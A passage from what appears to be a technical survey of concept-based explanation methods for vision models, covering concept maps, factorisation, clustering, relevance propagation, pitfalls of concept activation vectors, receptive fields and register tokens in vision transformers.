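Because $n$ is the same for every image, brightness can be compared between images. If $n = 4$, a position with a score of 3 has a brightness of 0.75, while an image whose highest score is 0.2 is almost black. The percentile cut in the original CLM experiments would have marked 2% of each image.

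ConEx's formula has no constant $b$ to separate concept from non-concept, so a moderately bright region may not show the concept. Suppose the segments with a concept average (4, 1) and the others average (2, 1). The weights are then (2, 0) and $n$ is 8. A typical position without the concept scores 4, so its brightness is 4/8 = 0.5.

In a user study with 58 participants, Elisha and colleagues highlighted one concept in an image and asked which of five sets of examples matched it. People chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier methods that find concepts automatically. The study shows that people could recognise the concepts, but it didn't measure whether the classifier uses them.

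### Finding parts without concept labels

All the methods so far need someone, or another model, to choose the concepts. Factorisation instead looks for a small number of activation patterns that can be added together to rebuild the activations at many positions. The usual technique is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF):

$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

When the factorization is applied to positions, each row of $A$ holds the channel values at one position. Each column of $W$ is a pattern across the channels, and $U$ gives the amount of each pattern at each position. If the patterns are (3, 1) and (0, 1), a position with the activation (3, 2) contains one unit of each, and a position with (6, 2) contains two units of the first and none of the second. Arranging one column of $U$ back into the grid gives a map of where the corresponding pattern occurs. The amounts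 can't be negative, so patterns can't cancel each other.

CRAFT (concept recursive activation factorization) is a well-known method based on non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). The factors it finds are numbered rather than named, so a person has to look at examples to decide what "factor 3" means. Some factors may have no simple description.

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, attach names by reversing the procedure. In their language-anchored decomposition (LAD), a language model proposes 25 visual concepts for a class. To locate them, LAD draws a small red circle at one grid position after another and uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how well each circled image fits each concept's name. These similarities form a fixed matrix $S$ in place of $U$, and LAD learns only the patterns:

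$$\min_{W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - S W^{\top}\rVert^2$$

For a new image, LAD keeps $W$ fixed and calculates the non-negative coefficients that best reconstruct the classifier's activations. LAD no longer uses CLIP at this stage, so the map depends on what the classifier computed for this image.

Akash and colleagues tested LAD on a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes. The insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are added back, and the deletion score how much it suffers when they are removed. Higher is better for both:

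| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | Yes |
| FACE, a form of NMF fitted to the classifier's output as well | 0.952 | 0.939 | No |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | No |
| ICE, an earlier method based on NMF | 0.907 | 0.545 | No |
| LAD with learned amounts instead of CLIP similarities | 0.942 | 0.507 | No |

On photographs of the retina, LAD also had the best deletion score, 0.954 compared with 0.863 for FACE. Fixing the amounts with CLIP produces patterns that matter more to the prediction than those from plain NMF on the same activations.

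But these scores can't show that the names are right. Swapping the labels "whiskers" and "green eyes" would leave the patterns, the maps and both scores unchanged. Names are especially uncertain when two concepts have nearly the same CLIP similarities everywhere, because the fit then determines only the sum of their patterns, not which pattern belongs to which name. Akash and colleagues show examples in which the "maple neck" map falls on the necks of several electric guitars. A stronger test would compare many such maps with masks of the named parts.

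Clustering is another way to find parts without labels. Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022), in *ECLAD*, enlarge the activations of several layers to the size of the image and stack them, so that every pixel gets one long vector $d_{ij}$ with information from early and late layers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the pixel vectors of a whole data set into a chosen number of groups, each with an average vector $\gamma_k$. To locate concept $k$ in a new image, ECLAD marks the pixels whose vectors are closer to $\gamma_k$ than to any other average:

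$$m^{k}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k = \arg\min_q \lVert d_{ij} - \gamma_q\rVert \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every pixel therefore belongs to exactly one concept. A pixel on a red, striped shirt can't count as both red and striped, and a pixel unlike anything in the data set still goes into the nearest group.

ECLAD scores a concept's importance separately from its location. It multiplies each pixel's vector by the gradient of the class score and averages the result over the concept's pixels. It then subtracts the average for images of other classes, so a concept with the same effect in every image, such as a common background, scores near zero.

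Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested ECLAD on artificial images containing the letter A or B, which determined the class, and a plus sign that occurred in both classes. In one ResNet-34, ECLAD found separate concepts for A, B and the plus sign, and rated the plus sign low in importance. ACE, which cuts images into segments before clustering them, found B and the plus sign but not A. ConceptShap found only B. Across 20 training runs for each combination of data set and network, ECLAD located the relevant shapes about as accurately as ACE and rated their importance more accurately than both alternatives.

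The researchers also applied ECLAD to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The three most important of its ten concepts appeared to be microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels, with a score of 1.0), exudates (fatty deposits, 0.8), and thin blood vessels (0.7). They named these concepts by looking at the maps, so the names are less certain than those for the artificial images.

### Tracing class evidence through a concept

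The maps of positions, factors and clusters show where a signal is present, even if it does not affect the class score. Concept relevance propagation instead shows which parts of the image contribute to the class score through a chosen channel. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the pixels by passing shares of it backwards through the network.

Suppose a class score is 10, and the backward pass assigns relevance of 6, 3 and 1 to three channels of a hidden layer. To examine the first channel, one sets the relevance of the other two to zero and continues the pass to the pixels. The values in the resulting map add up to 6 if no relevance gets lost, and the map shows which parts of the image contributed to the class score through that channel.

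In the invented ferry classifier from the first section, the gull channel had no effect on the ferry score, so its share of that score is zero and its relevance map is blank even when the photograph is full of gulls. A CLM for gulls would highlight the birds in the same photograph. Both maps are correct, because the CLM shows what contributes to the concept score and the relevance map shows what contributes to the ferry score.

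The method also suits networks with many outputs. An object detector gives each box its own class score, so one can start from the score of a single bus and measure how much of a "road" channel's contribution came from outside the box. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so one can start from the combined scores of all pixels labelled "bus". Such maps can show that the network recognises an object partly by its surroundings.

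A single channel often responds to several things, and a concept is often spread over many channels. ConEx therefore combines relevance with its own channel weights. With $S_{ijh}$ for the relevance of channel $h$ at one position and $M_{ij}$ for the concept map from before, the combined map is

$$C_{ij} = M_{ij} \sum_h \max(0, w_h)\, S_{ijh}$$

A position on a concept's map is bright only if the concept is present there and the channels associated with it contribute to the class. ConEx adds the maps for all of a class's concepts, weighting each by the relative drop in class probability when that concept's region is blanked out.

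Elisha and colleagues compared this sum with ordinary attribution maps on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50. Their insertion test reveals the brightest regions first and records how the class probability recovers. ConEx scored 59.2 on this test. The attribution method Grad-CAM scored 54.9 alone and 58.7 when it replaced layer-wise relevance in ConEx. The same substitution raised the score of SHAP, another attribution method, from 47.5 to 57.0.

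Part of this improvement may arise because ConEx already blanks out each concept's region and gives more weight to the concepts that matter, which is close to what insertion and deletion tests measure. Elisha and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts can be removed individually, so the test doesn't depend on blanking out pixels. ConEx did slightly better than the best alternatives on this test, scoring 0.78 against 0.76 for including all the important parts and 0.64 against 0.61 for including only important ones.

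### One vector per image

Net2Vec learns one set of weights from all the images of a concept, which assumes that the network represents the concept in much the same way in every image. Mikriukov and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting a separate set of weights, which they call a local concept embedding, to each image. They used the Net2Vec objective with a single image and its mask, such as the outline of the cars in a street scene.

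The embedding records which channels distinguish the concept from the background in that particular image. It can't locate anything new there, because the mask already shows where the concept is. With embedding vectors from 3,000 images, one per image, one can group the vectors or plot them with UMAP. Each point on the plot then represents the channel weights behind one image's concept map.

In tests on 950 examples from MS COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with outlined objects, the average IoU between the maps and the masks was between 0.55 and 0.77 in most layers. The main exceptions were early layers of Swin, a transformer that at first processes small windows of the image separately.

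This result is weaker than it looks, because Mikriukov and colleagues measured the match on the same image they used to fit the weights. In a layer with 49 positions and several hundred channels, some set of weights can usually produce any pattern over the 49 positions. Weights might therefore also fit a random mask well, and comparing that fit with the fit to the concept's mask would show how much of the match depends on the concept.

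Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the vectors in their original space and, separately, on a UMAP plot. In both cases, one category often occupied several regions, and different categories often shared a region. The clustering in the original space doesn't use UMAP, so the projection can't have created these patterns.

For "car", they found separate groups of nearby, mid-distance and distant cars in two object detectors, but only the nearby and mid-distance groups in four image classifiers. The distant group may be missing because ImageNet mostly shows large objects and the late layers have coarse grids. They chose the cut-off between groups by hand, so the number of groups partly depends on that choice.

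The vectors for cars, trucks and buses overlapped in one of the detectors, DETR. The researchers looked at the images in the mixed groups and found two causes. Some vehicles had been outlined twice, once as a car and once as a truck, which produced almost identical vectors. The label "truck" also covered vans, pickups and large lorries, which look quite different. The method can also find faulty annotations. For example, one image whose vector was far from all others in its category showed a capybara with only its outline marked.

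Purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common category in their group, varied between networks and layers. On MS COCO, it was highest in the last layer of Swin, at 0.61. In DETR, it was 0.48 in an intermediate layer and 0.22 in the last layer tested.

This may show that a network represents near and distant cars differently, but each vector also depends on the background from which it had to separate the car. A large car in front of a building and a small one on an open road could get different vectors even if the network represented both cars in the same way. Mikriukov and colleagues regard this sensitivity as useful for finding similar scenes. When they searched for images with vectors similar to that of a cat beside a monitor, they found other cats beside monitors.

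A group's average vector provides a partial check because it can be applied to other images. These group averages matched the masks about as well as Net2Vec or slightly better, while a single average over all the images did worse than Net2Vec. This supports the idea that a concept has several distinct versions. However, the comparison favours the groups because it used the best-matching group average for each image.

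### Using only the strongest tokens

In a vision transformer, one can score each patch token with the same dot product, but the resulting maps are often noisy. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (*The SuperActivator Mechanism*, 2025) examined such maps in CLIP and a version of Llama, both of which process images and text. In photographs labelled by surface material, they compared tokens inside the regions labelled with a concept to tokens from images without it. Even in the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside the regions scored higher than 98% of the tokens from images without the concept.

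The strongest tokens were much more reliable. Most images with a concept contained at least one token above that level. The researchers call tokens above a chosen threshold $\tau$ SuperActivators, and predict that a concept is present if an image contains at least one:

$$\max_i\; v_C \cdot z_i \ge \tau$$

where $z_i$ is the vector of token $i$. With Llama on MS COCO, this rule had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average over all tokens and 0.57 for the class token. Asking the model directly whether the concept was in the image gave 0.69. For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5 to 10% of the tokens inside the concept passed the threshold. A lower threshold admitted too many tokens from elsewhere.

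Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified form of self-attention in which tokens with a strong concept score attend most to one another. If $s_i$ is token $i$'s score, one step changes it to

$$s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

If one of ten tokens has a score of 1, another has 0.5 and the other eight have 0, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, one step changes these scores to 1.286, 0.710 and 0.150. The gap between the top two tokens grows from 0.5 to 0.577, and the gap between the second token and the other eight grows from 0.5 to 0.560. Repeating the step at first moves the strongest tokens further from the rest. Later the relative differences shrink, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real networks have too few layers to reach that stage.

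A handful of strong tokens shows that a concept is present but doesn't outline it. To make a full map, Goldberg and colleagues average the vectors of the strong tokens in the image, then use an ordinary attribution method to find which patches make the image's tokens similar to this average. On MS COCO, these maps matched masks drawn by people at least as well as maps based on the general concept vector did, for all nine attribution methods tested. In one kitchen scene, the map from the general "person" vector also highlighted jars and pans, while the map from the local average highlighted mainly the person.

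The comparison of maps used only images that contained the concept and at least one strong token, so the results don't show how often the method produces a convincing map for a concept that isn't in the image. The tests also didn't include networks trained only to classify images. Some of those networks have outlier tokens that carry information about the whole image, so a strong token may not lie on the object.

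### What each method needs and explains

The methods differ most in how much labelling they need and in which number their maps explain.

| Method | Labels or other help | Gradients or a backward pass | Finest detail | What the map explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Concept masks | No | The layer's grid | One channel's response |
| Net2Vec | Concept masks | Only to learn the weights | The layer's grid | A concept score at each position |
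| ConEx | Class names, a language model and a segmentation model | Only for the class version | The layer's grid | A concept score, or its contribution to a class |
| NMF on positions | None for concepts | No | The layer's grid | The amount of a recurring pattern |
| LAD | Class names, a language model and CLIP | No | The layer's grid | The amount of a named pattern |
| ECLAD | None for concepts | Only for importance | Pixels, interpolated from several layers | The nearest group of pixel vectors |
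| Concept relevance propagation | A chosen channel | Yes | Pixels | A class score, through that channel |
| Local concept embeddings | A mask for every image | Only to fit the weights | The layer's grid | How to rebuild a known mask |
| SuperActivators | Concept labels to learn the vector and threshold | Depends on the attribution method | Patches | Similarity to the strongest tokens |

A position map is only as detailed as the layer's grid. ResNet-50's last block gives 49 scores, and enlarging them to the size of the image blends them into a smooth map without adding detail. However, a position map needs only one run of the network, while p-CLM needs about 400.

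A position map shows where a concept's score is located in the layer, which isn't necessarily where the visual evidence is in the photograph. Receptive fields in late layers can cover the whole image, so a high score in the top left may depend on something at the bottom right. p-CLM, g-CLM and concept relevance propagation can reveal this dependence because they trace the score back to the input, which a position map doesn't do.

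## When concept vectors and layer positions are misread

A concept map can be computed without error and still mislead readers, who usually trust the vector's label and the location of the bright spot. A CAV labelled "red" may also respond to triangles, and a bright position in a late layer may score highly because of pixels far away from it. Finding these problems takes separate checks.

### Artificial images with known rules

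Nicolson and colleagues tested CAVs on Elements, a set of artificial images they generated. Each image is 256 pixels wide and contains four shapes in random places. In the simple version, a shape is a square, circle, triangle or plus sign, comes in one of three colours, and is solid, spotted or striped. Every combination of two or three properties is a class, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", which makes 69 classes. One image can belong to many of them.

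The researchers trained small convolutional networks on these images. On the standard version, which has more shapes and colours, the network classified 99.98% of new images correctly. It could hardly do this without distinguishing all the colours, shapes and textures. It also had to encode which properties belong to the same shape, since an image with a striped circle and a solid triangle contains no striped triangle. With real photographs, nobody knows in advance which concepts an accurate network must use.

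### When "red" also means "triangle"

A CAV is entangled with a second concept if images of the second concept also score higher along it. To study this, Nicolson and colleagues made three versions of the simple data set. In the first, every combination of properties was equally likely. In the second, all red shapes were triangles, but triangles could have other colours. In the third, all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red. They trained a network on each version and compared the CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

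The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a slight positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept. The high TCAV score of "red" for the class "striped triangles", described in the first section, came from the second network. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high in several layers.

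The second network made no errors on the striped triangles in the test images, and some of those were green or blue, so it doesn't need red. But red could still add to the score. If the test images followed the same rule as the training images, every red shape in them was a triangle, so relying on red would cause no errors. A striped red square would be a better test, although the network never saw one in training.

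The example pictures may also have contributed. For "red", the researchers used images with four red shapes, in combinations that occur in the data set. In the second version, these were presumably four red triangles. As in the sideburns case, regardless of what the network has learned, a linear classifier trained on such pictures can use either the color or the shape.

Entanglement can also be negative. Each shape has only one colour, and the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from "green" and "blue", so it also meant "not green" and "not blue". The effect was weaker in the version with six colours. This fits the formula for evenly spread directions from the discussion of neural collapse, which gives a cosine of −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six.

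A concept localization map (CLM) can highlight regions that lower the concept score. Suppose the score is $r - 0.5g - 0.5b$, where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are channels for red, green and blue. In an image where a red square sets $r$ to 2 and a blue square sets $b$ to 2, the score is 1. Covering the red square lowers the score by 2, and covering the blue square raises it by 1. A patch-based map that keeps the sign distinguishes the two squares, but a gradient map that squares its values highlights both.

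As a remedy, Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the similarities between the CAVs of related concepts and comparing them with what one would expect. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the example pictures show a hedge beside a path or road, which would explain the unexpected similarity to "hedge". The check only covers concepts for which someone has made a CAV, so it will miss a confusion with something nobody thought of.

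### Layers that disagree

Researchers often make a CAV in one layer and draw conclusions about the whole network. This would be safe if CAVs for the same concept had the same effect in every layer. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activation $a$ of an earlier layer into that of a later one. Two CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every image,

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

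The ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, already prevents this. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If $v_1$ adds 1 to a channel whose value is 2 for one image and −3 for another, the output rises from 2 to 3 for the first image but stays at 0 for the second, so no single $v_2$ fits both. Nicolson and colleagues proved that the equation can hold for all activations only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats at intervals of $v_1$, which is an unlikely form for a trained network.

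They also measured the mismatch in the ResNet-50, using CAVs for stripes. Some error remained even with the best-fitting $v_2$ they found. Ordinary CAVs had more error than this $v_2$ but less than CAVs from random pictures, so CAVs from different layers are related but not equivalent.

TCAV scores can therefore change with the layer, even when the concept classifiers are highly accurate. In Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for the class "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next, although the linear classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in both. In the ResNet-50, stripes appeared to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but not in earlier ones. The classifiers for stripes were at least 96% accurate in every layer tested.

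To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class:

$$S = \left|\,2\left(\frac{m}{L} - 0.5\right)\right|$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $m$ is the number of layers in which the TCAV score is higher than the average for random CAVs. The score across layers is 0.5 if six of eight layers indicate a positive effect, and 0 if four do.

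| | Elements | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with complete disagreement (0) | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Pairs at 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |

If the result at each of eight layers were a coin toss, the average would be 0.27, so the layers mostly agree. Still, they disagreed substantially on about one pair in four on Elements and one in seven on ImageNet, and someone who tests only one layer can't tell whether their pair is one of these.

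The researchers suspect that different layers represent different components of a concept. They started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise the score along the CAV for "car". Early layers produced box-like shapes, and later layers produced recognisable parts of cars. A CLM made from an early layer might therefore mark any box-like object.

They advise making CAVs in several layers. For TCAV, one layer to avoid is the last one before a purely linear step to the class scores, because the class score there changes at the same rate along the CAV for every image, which gives a single CAV a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1. If the remaining layers disagree, there may be no good reason to believe one over another. In the melanoma network from the first section, rulers appeared to raise the malignancy score in one layer and lower it in another, and the two CAVs' accuracies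 differed by less than one percentage point.

### Vectors that encode a place

A CAV trained on the full array can encode a place as well as a concept. If all the example pictures show stripes on the left, the linear classifier has no reason to give weight to positions on the right, and the result is a CAV for "stripes on the left". To reveal this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the weights back into the layer's grid and compute the length of the vector at each position, which they call the spatial norm:

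$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_c v_{ijc}^2}$$

A position with weights of 3 and −4 has a spatial norm of 5 and can change the concept score a great deal. Averaging the weights gives −0.5, which would make the position look nearly irrelevant. A position with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the concept score or to TCAV.

When the red shapes in the example pictures from Elements could be anywhere, the average norms were uniform. When the shapes were all on the left, the norms were high on the left and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers also greyed out either the middle or the edges of striped photographs, and the norms were again higher in the part that was still visible.

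If a photograph has a zebra on each side and a "stripes" CAV has weight only on the left, covering the right-hand zebra barely changes the concept score, so the CLM leaves that zebra dark. This error comes from the example pictures used to train the CAV, but a reader might conclude that the network missed the second zebra.

Unevenness can also arise by chance. Individual CAVs for stripes in the ResNet-50 had uneven norms across the image, and the pattern changed with the random images used for contrast. Only the average over 30 CAVs was uniform. A CLM made from a single CAV may therefore favour some parts of the image by chance. Averaging many CAVs into one vector, as the ExAID program does, should reduce this. Randomly flipping the example images or moving the concept around in them is another remedy. Pooling the activations before training the CAV removes the position-specific weights.

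Location-dependent CAVs can be useful when made deliberately, because comparing CAVs for different locations shows whether a network treats a concept differently depending on where it appears. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, TCAV scores were high for "stripes on the left" but often did not differ from chance for "stripes on the right". They found a similar but weaker difference in a vision transformer, where they could not use spatial norms to display it.

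### How negative examples changed the skin-lesion vectors

A CAV depends as much on the images without the concept as on the images with it. Nicolson and colleagues found this with their melanoma network. They had labels for clinical signs such as blood vessels and streaks, each rated as regular, irregular or absent. The CAVs for these signs were only 50 to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random lesion images, where guessing gives 50%. They reached the 60 to 75% given in the first section only when the negatives were images labelled "absent".

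Using "absent" images as negatives gave better accuracy, but CAVs with opposed meanings were then often the most similar to each other. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels and zero or less with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives, and the researchers suspect that the shared negative images caused it.

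For example, suppose that one channel responds to how regular the vessels are and another to whether there are any, and that the average activations are (1, 3) for regular vessels, (−1, 3) for irregular vessels and (0, 0) for images without vessels. If each CAV is the difference between the positive and negative averages, using images without vessels as negatives gives (1, 3) for regular vessels and (−1, 3) for irregular ones. Their cosine similarity is 0.8 because both mainly encode the presence of vessels. Using irregular-vessel images as negatives for regular vessels instead gives (2, 0), which encodes only regularity. The negatives should therefore differ from the positives in the property of interest and in as little else as possible.

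The TCAV scores looked plausible. The irregular signs tended to raise the malignancy score, as a dermatologist would expect, across layers and with either set of negatives. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores, because one set was too inaccurate and the other did not seem to represent the right concepts. A plausible score is weak evidence that a CAV is sound if a flawed CAV would have given the same score.

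The CAVs for possible confounders were better. Spatial norms for dark corners were highest in the corners, at least in earlier layers, but those for dark borders were high only along the top. Randomly flipping the example images raised the accuracy for all the confounders but hardly evened out the norms for borders. Tests with these CAVs gave weak evidence that dark corners affected the diagnosis and were inconclusive for rulers.

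Nicolson and colleagues also reviewed published work with CAVs and found that almost nobody had made these checks. Their list of papers that could have benefited includes one from 2020 in which Lucieri and colleagues applied CAVs to skin-lesion classifiers. A different paper introduced CLMs that year, but CLMs start from the same kind of vector, so the checks are just as relevant to them.

### What one position depends on

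A position map can mislead even with a perfect CAV, because positions in late layers have large receptive fields. How much it misleads depends on the size of the effective receptive field, the central part of the theoretical field that has most of the influence on the activation there.

To see why the two fields differ, consider a row of pixels and three layers, each with a filter three positions wide. One output can depend on seven pixels. The number of paths from each pixel to the output is

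$$1,\; 3,\; 6,\; 7,\; 6,\; 3,\; 1$$

If all weights are equal, the central pixel has seven times the influence of a pixel at either end. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. As the number of layers grows, these counts approach a bell curve.

*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes how to measure the effective field of a trained network by computing the gradient of a position with respect to every pixel and averaging over many images. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) did this for VGG-16, a convolutional network with an input 224 pixels wide, in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*. The layer they examined has a 14 by 14 grid of positions, spaced 16 pixels apart, and a theoretical field 196 pixels wide. The effective field closely matched a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels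 horizontally and 33 vertically.

By a rough calculation from these figures, the 16-pixel square that a position seems to stand for accounts for only about 4% of the influence on it. Including 90% requires a square 128 pixels wide, which covers a third of the image. The theoretical field overstates how much of the image influences a position, but the grid understates it by much more.

Luo and colleagues measured a ResNet for street scenes with a theoretical receptive field of 505 pixels. Its effective receptive field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. For ResNet-50, *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports that the effective field grows by a factor of 2.29 on average from one stage to the next, while the grid spacing doubles. The receptive fields of neighbouring positions therefore overlap at least as much in late layers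 as in early ones.

### Enlarging a coarse map

Software usually enlarges a position map to fit over a photograph by bilinear interpolation, giving each pixel a weighted average of the values at the four nearest positions. A single bright position in VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid then becomes a blurred spot at most 32 pixels wide, although the evidence for it may come from an area four times as wide. With ResNet-50's coarser grid, the smooth edges can look like the outline of an object.

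Kim, Koo and colleagues propose spreading each position's value $m_{ij}$ over the effective field instead:

$$M(x, y) = \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\, \exp\left[-\frac{(x - 16i)^2}{2\sigma_X^2} - \frac{(y - 16j)^2}{2\sigma_Y^2}\right]$$

where $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the measured standard deviations. The map becomes blurrier, which is a fairer picture of what the layer can locate. They tested this on maps for class scores by keeping the half of each image that the map rated highest and covering the rest. The network's confidence fell by 40% on average, compared with 48% for the standard method, Grad-CAM. They also changed how the map weights the channels, so not all of the improvement is due to the enlargement.

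The bell curve is an average over many images, so it can't show where the evidence was in a particular one. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) examines this problem in classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned examples. These classifiers typically explain a match by drawing a box around the top 5% of the enlarged map. The paper argues that nothing justifies such a small box when the receptive field covers the whole image, because every pixel can affect the match. Influence is concentrated around the position in the effective field, which weakens this argument, but the box is still probably too small.

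A direct check is to cover everything outside the bright region and recompute the concept score inside it. If the score stays about the same, the evidence was local. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) builds this idea into training. The network processes each image twice, the second time with only the most active region visible, and learns to produce similar maps both times. This training produces a new network, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

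*FeatUp* (2024) learns a finer grid of activations from many slightly shifted versions of the image, without changing the classifier, much as one can combine several blurred photographs into a sharper one. This can make a map more detailed, but the activation at each position still depends on the wider area around it. The simplest remedy is to draw a 7 by 7 map as 49 visible squares, so that the reader can see how coarse it is.

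### Background tokens that describe the whole image

In some vision transformers, a few outlier tokens lose much of the information about their own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that these tokens' vectors were about ten times as long as the others. In the largest version of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, outliers made up 2.37% of all tokens. They appeared from about the 15th of 40 layers onwards, mostly in patches that resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

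Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what information the tokens contained. The classifiers identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17% of the time from an ordinary token and 79% from a long one. They were worse at predicting a token's position or the pixels of its patch when the token was long. Darcet and colleagues suggested that the network learns to recognise patches with little useful information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

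A background token with a large length can produce a bright spot in empty sky. A token's score is the product of its length, the length of the CAV and the cosine of the angle between them. If the CAV has length 1, an ordinary token of length 30 on a dog, with a cosine of 0.5, scores 15. A background token of length 300 scores 30, even with a cosine of only 0.1. Using the cosine alone would remove the effect of length, as would most of the normalisation steps in these networks. But the background token's cosine may also be high if the token encodes that there is a dog somewhere in the picture.

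In 2023, Darcet and colleagues remedied this by training the network with a few additional tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The registers gave the network another place for global information, and the long patch tokens disappeared. The researchers then used the activations to find objects without labels. On one set of photographs, the share of correct locations rose from 35% to 55% for DINOv2 and from 12% to 27% for DeiT-III, a transformer trained as an image classifier. For OpenCLIP, which learns from images and captions, it fell slightly, from 39% to 37%, so clean maps are evidently not enough to make every network good at locating objects.

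### Moving the outliers without retraining

Registers are of little use for inspecting an existing network unless they can be added after training. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to do this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. In a version of OpenCLIP, they traced the long tokens to fewer than ten neurons in one layer, which were strongly active at exactly the positions where long tokens then appeared. Their method searches for these "register neurons" automatically by averaging each neuron's activity at the long tokens' positions over many images.

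They then add one empty token to the input. While the network runs, they copy each register neuron's highest value to this token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long vector now forms in the added token, and the image patches keep vectors of ordinary length. Switching the neurons off entirely doesn't work, because the network needs the information. When Jiang and colleagues tried this in OpenCLIP, ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%.

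With the added token, DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 86.3%. Its score for finding objects rose from 32% to 54%, close to the 56% scored by a version trained with registers. OpenCLIP's score on this task again barely changed. But when the researchers used its attention to separate objects from the background, the overlap with the true outlines rose from 35% to 40%.

An experiment with misleading text shows that the outliers replace local information. CLIP often misclassifies an object if someone writes the name of another object on it, and did so in 50.5% of the test images. When Jiang and colleagues moved the long tokens onto the patches with the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the writing in the image itself.

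The method's advantage for concept maps is that it leaves the weights unchanged. Strictly speaking, a map made this way explains the edited network, so it is worth checking that the image's class scores hardly change. Jiang and colleagues tested only a few models and looked only at neurons, though other parts of the network may also help create the outliers.

### Which transformers are affected

Darcet and colleagues found long tokens only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated and extended their experiments in 2026 and found that size is a poor guide to whether a model has long tokens or how long they are. Small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP had them, and the base version of OpenCLIP had longer ones than a much larger version. The original DINO and the smaller DINOv2 models had none.

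They compared the longest 2% of tokens in each model with the rest. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees one token, and the error in reconstructing the pixels of the token's own patch:

| Model | Image class, ordinary token | Image class, long token | Pixel error, ordinary token | Pixel error, long token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50% | 68% | 337 | 926 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59% | 69% | 573 | 984 |
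| DeiT-III, medium | 69% | 79% | 801 | 1,506 |
| DINOv2, small | 56% | 57% | 383 | 522 |
| Swin, small | 74% | 76% | 3,945 | 3,687 |
| PVT, b2 | 69% | 64% | 3,826 | 5,132 |

The first three models fit the original explanation, with more information about the whole image in the long tokens and less about the patch. The small DINOv2 has no real outliers, and its longest tokens differ little from the rest. Swin and PVT, which shrink their grids from stage to stage, behave differently. Swin's long tokens were slightly better than ordinary tokens for reconstructing their own patch. In PVT, a classifier could predict a long token's position every time, compared with 38% of the time for ordinary tokens. Predicting the position of long tokens would be easy if they always occurred in the same places.

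The evidence is less clear for position than for pixels. In the medium DeiT-III, a classifier correctly predicted the exact position of only 7 to 8% of tokens, whether long or ordinary. In OpenCLIP, it was exactly right slightly more often for long tokens than for ordinary ones, but its predictions for long tokens were further off on average.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that a token can receive a lot of attention from the class token without being unusually long. Earlier work had treated the two as the same thing. In the large version of DINOv2, some attention maps had bright spots where the token lengths were normal, so attention maps alone can't show whether a network produces unusually long tokens. A better check is to run a few thousand images through the network and plot the lengths of the patch tokens before the final normalisation. If the plot shows a separate group of very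 long tokens, the network needs registers, or a concept map from that layer should at least mark the affected patches.

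## Whether the classifier relies on the region a map highlights

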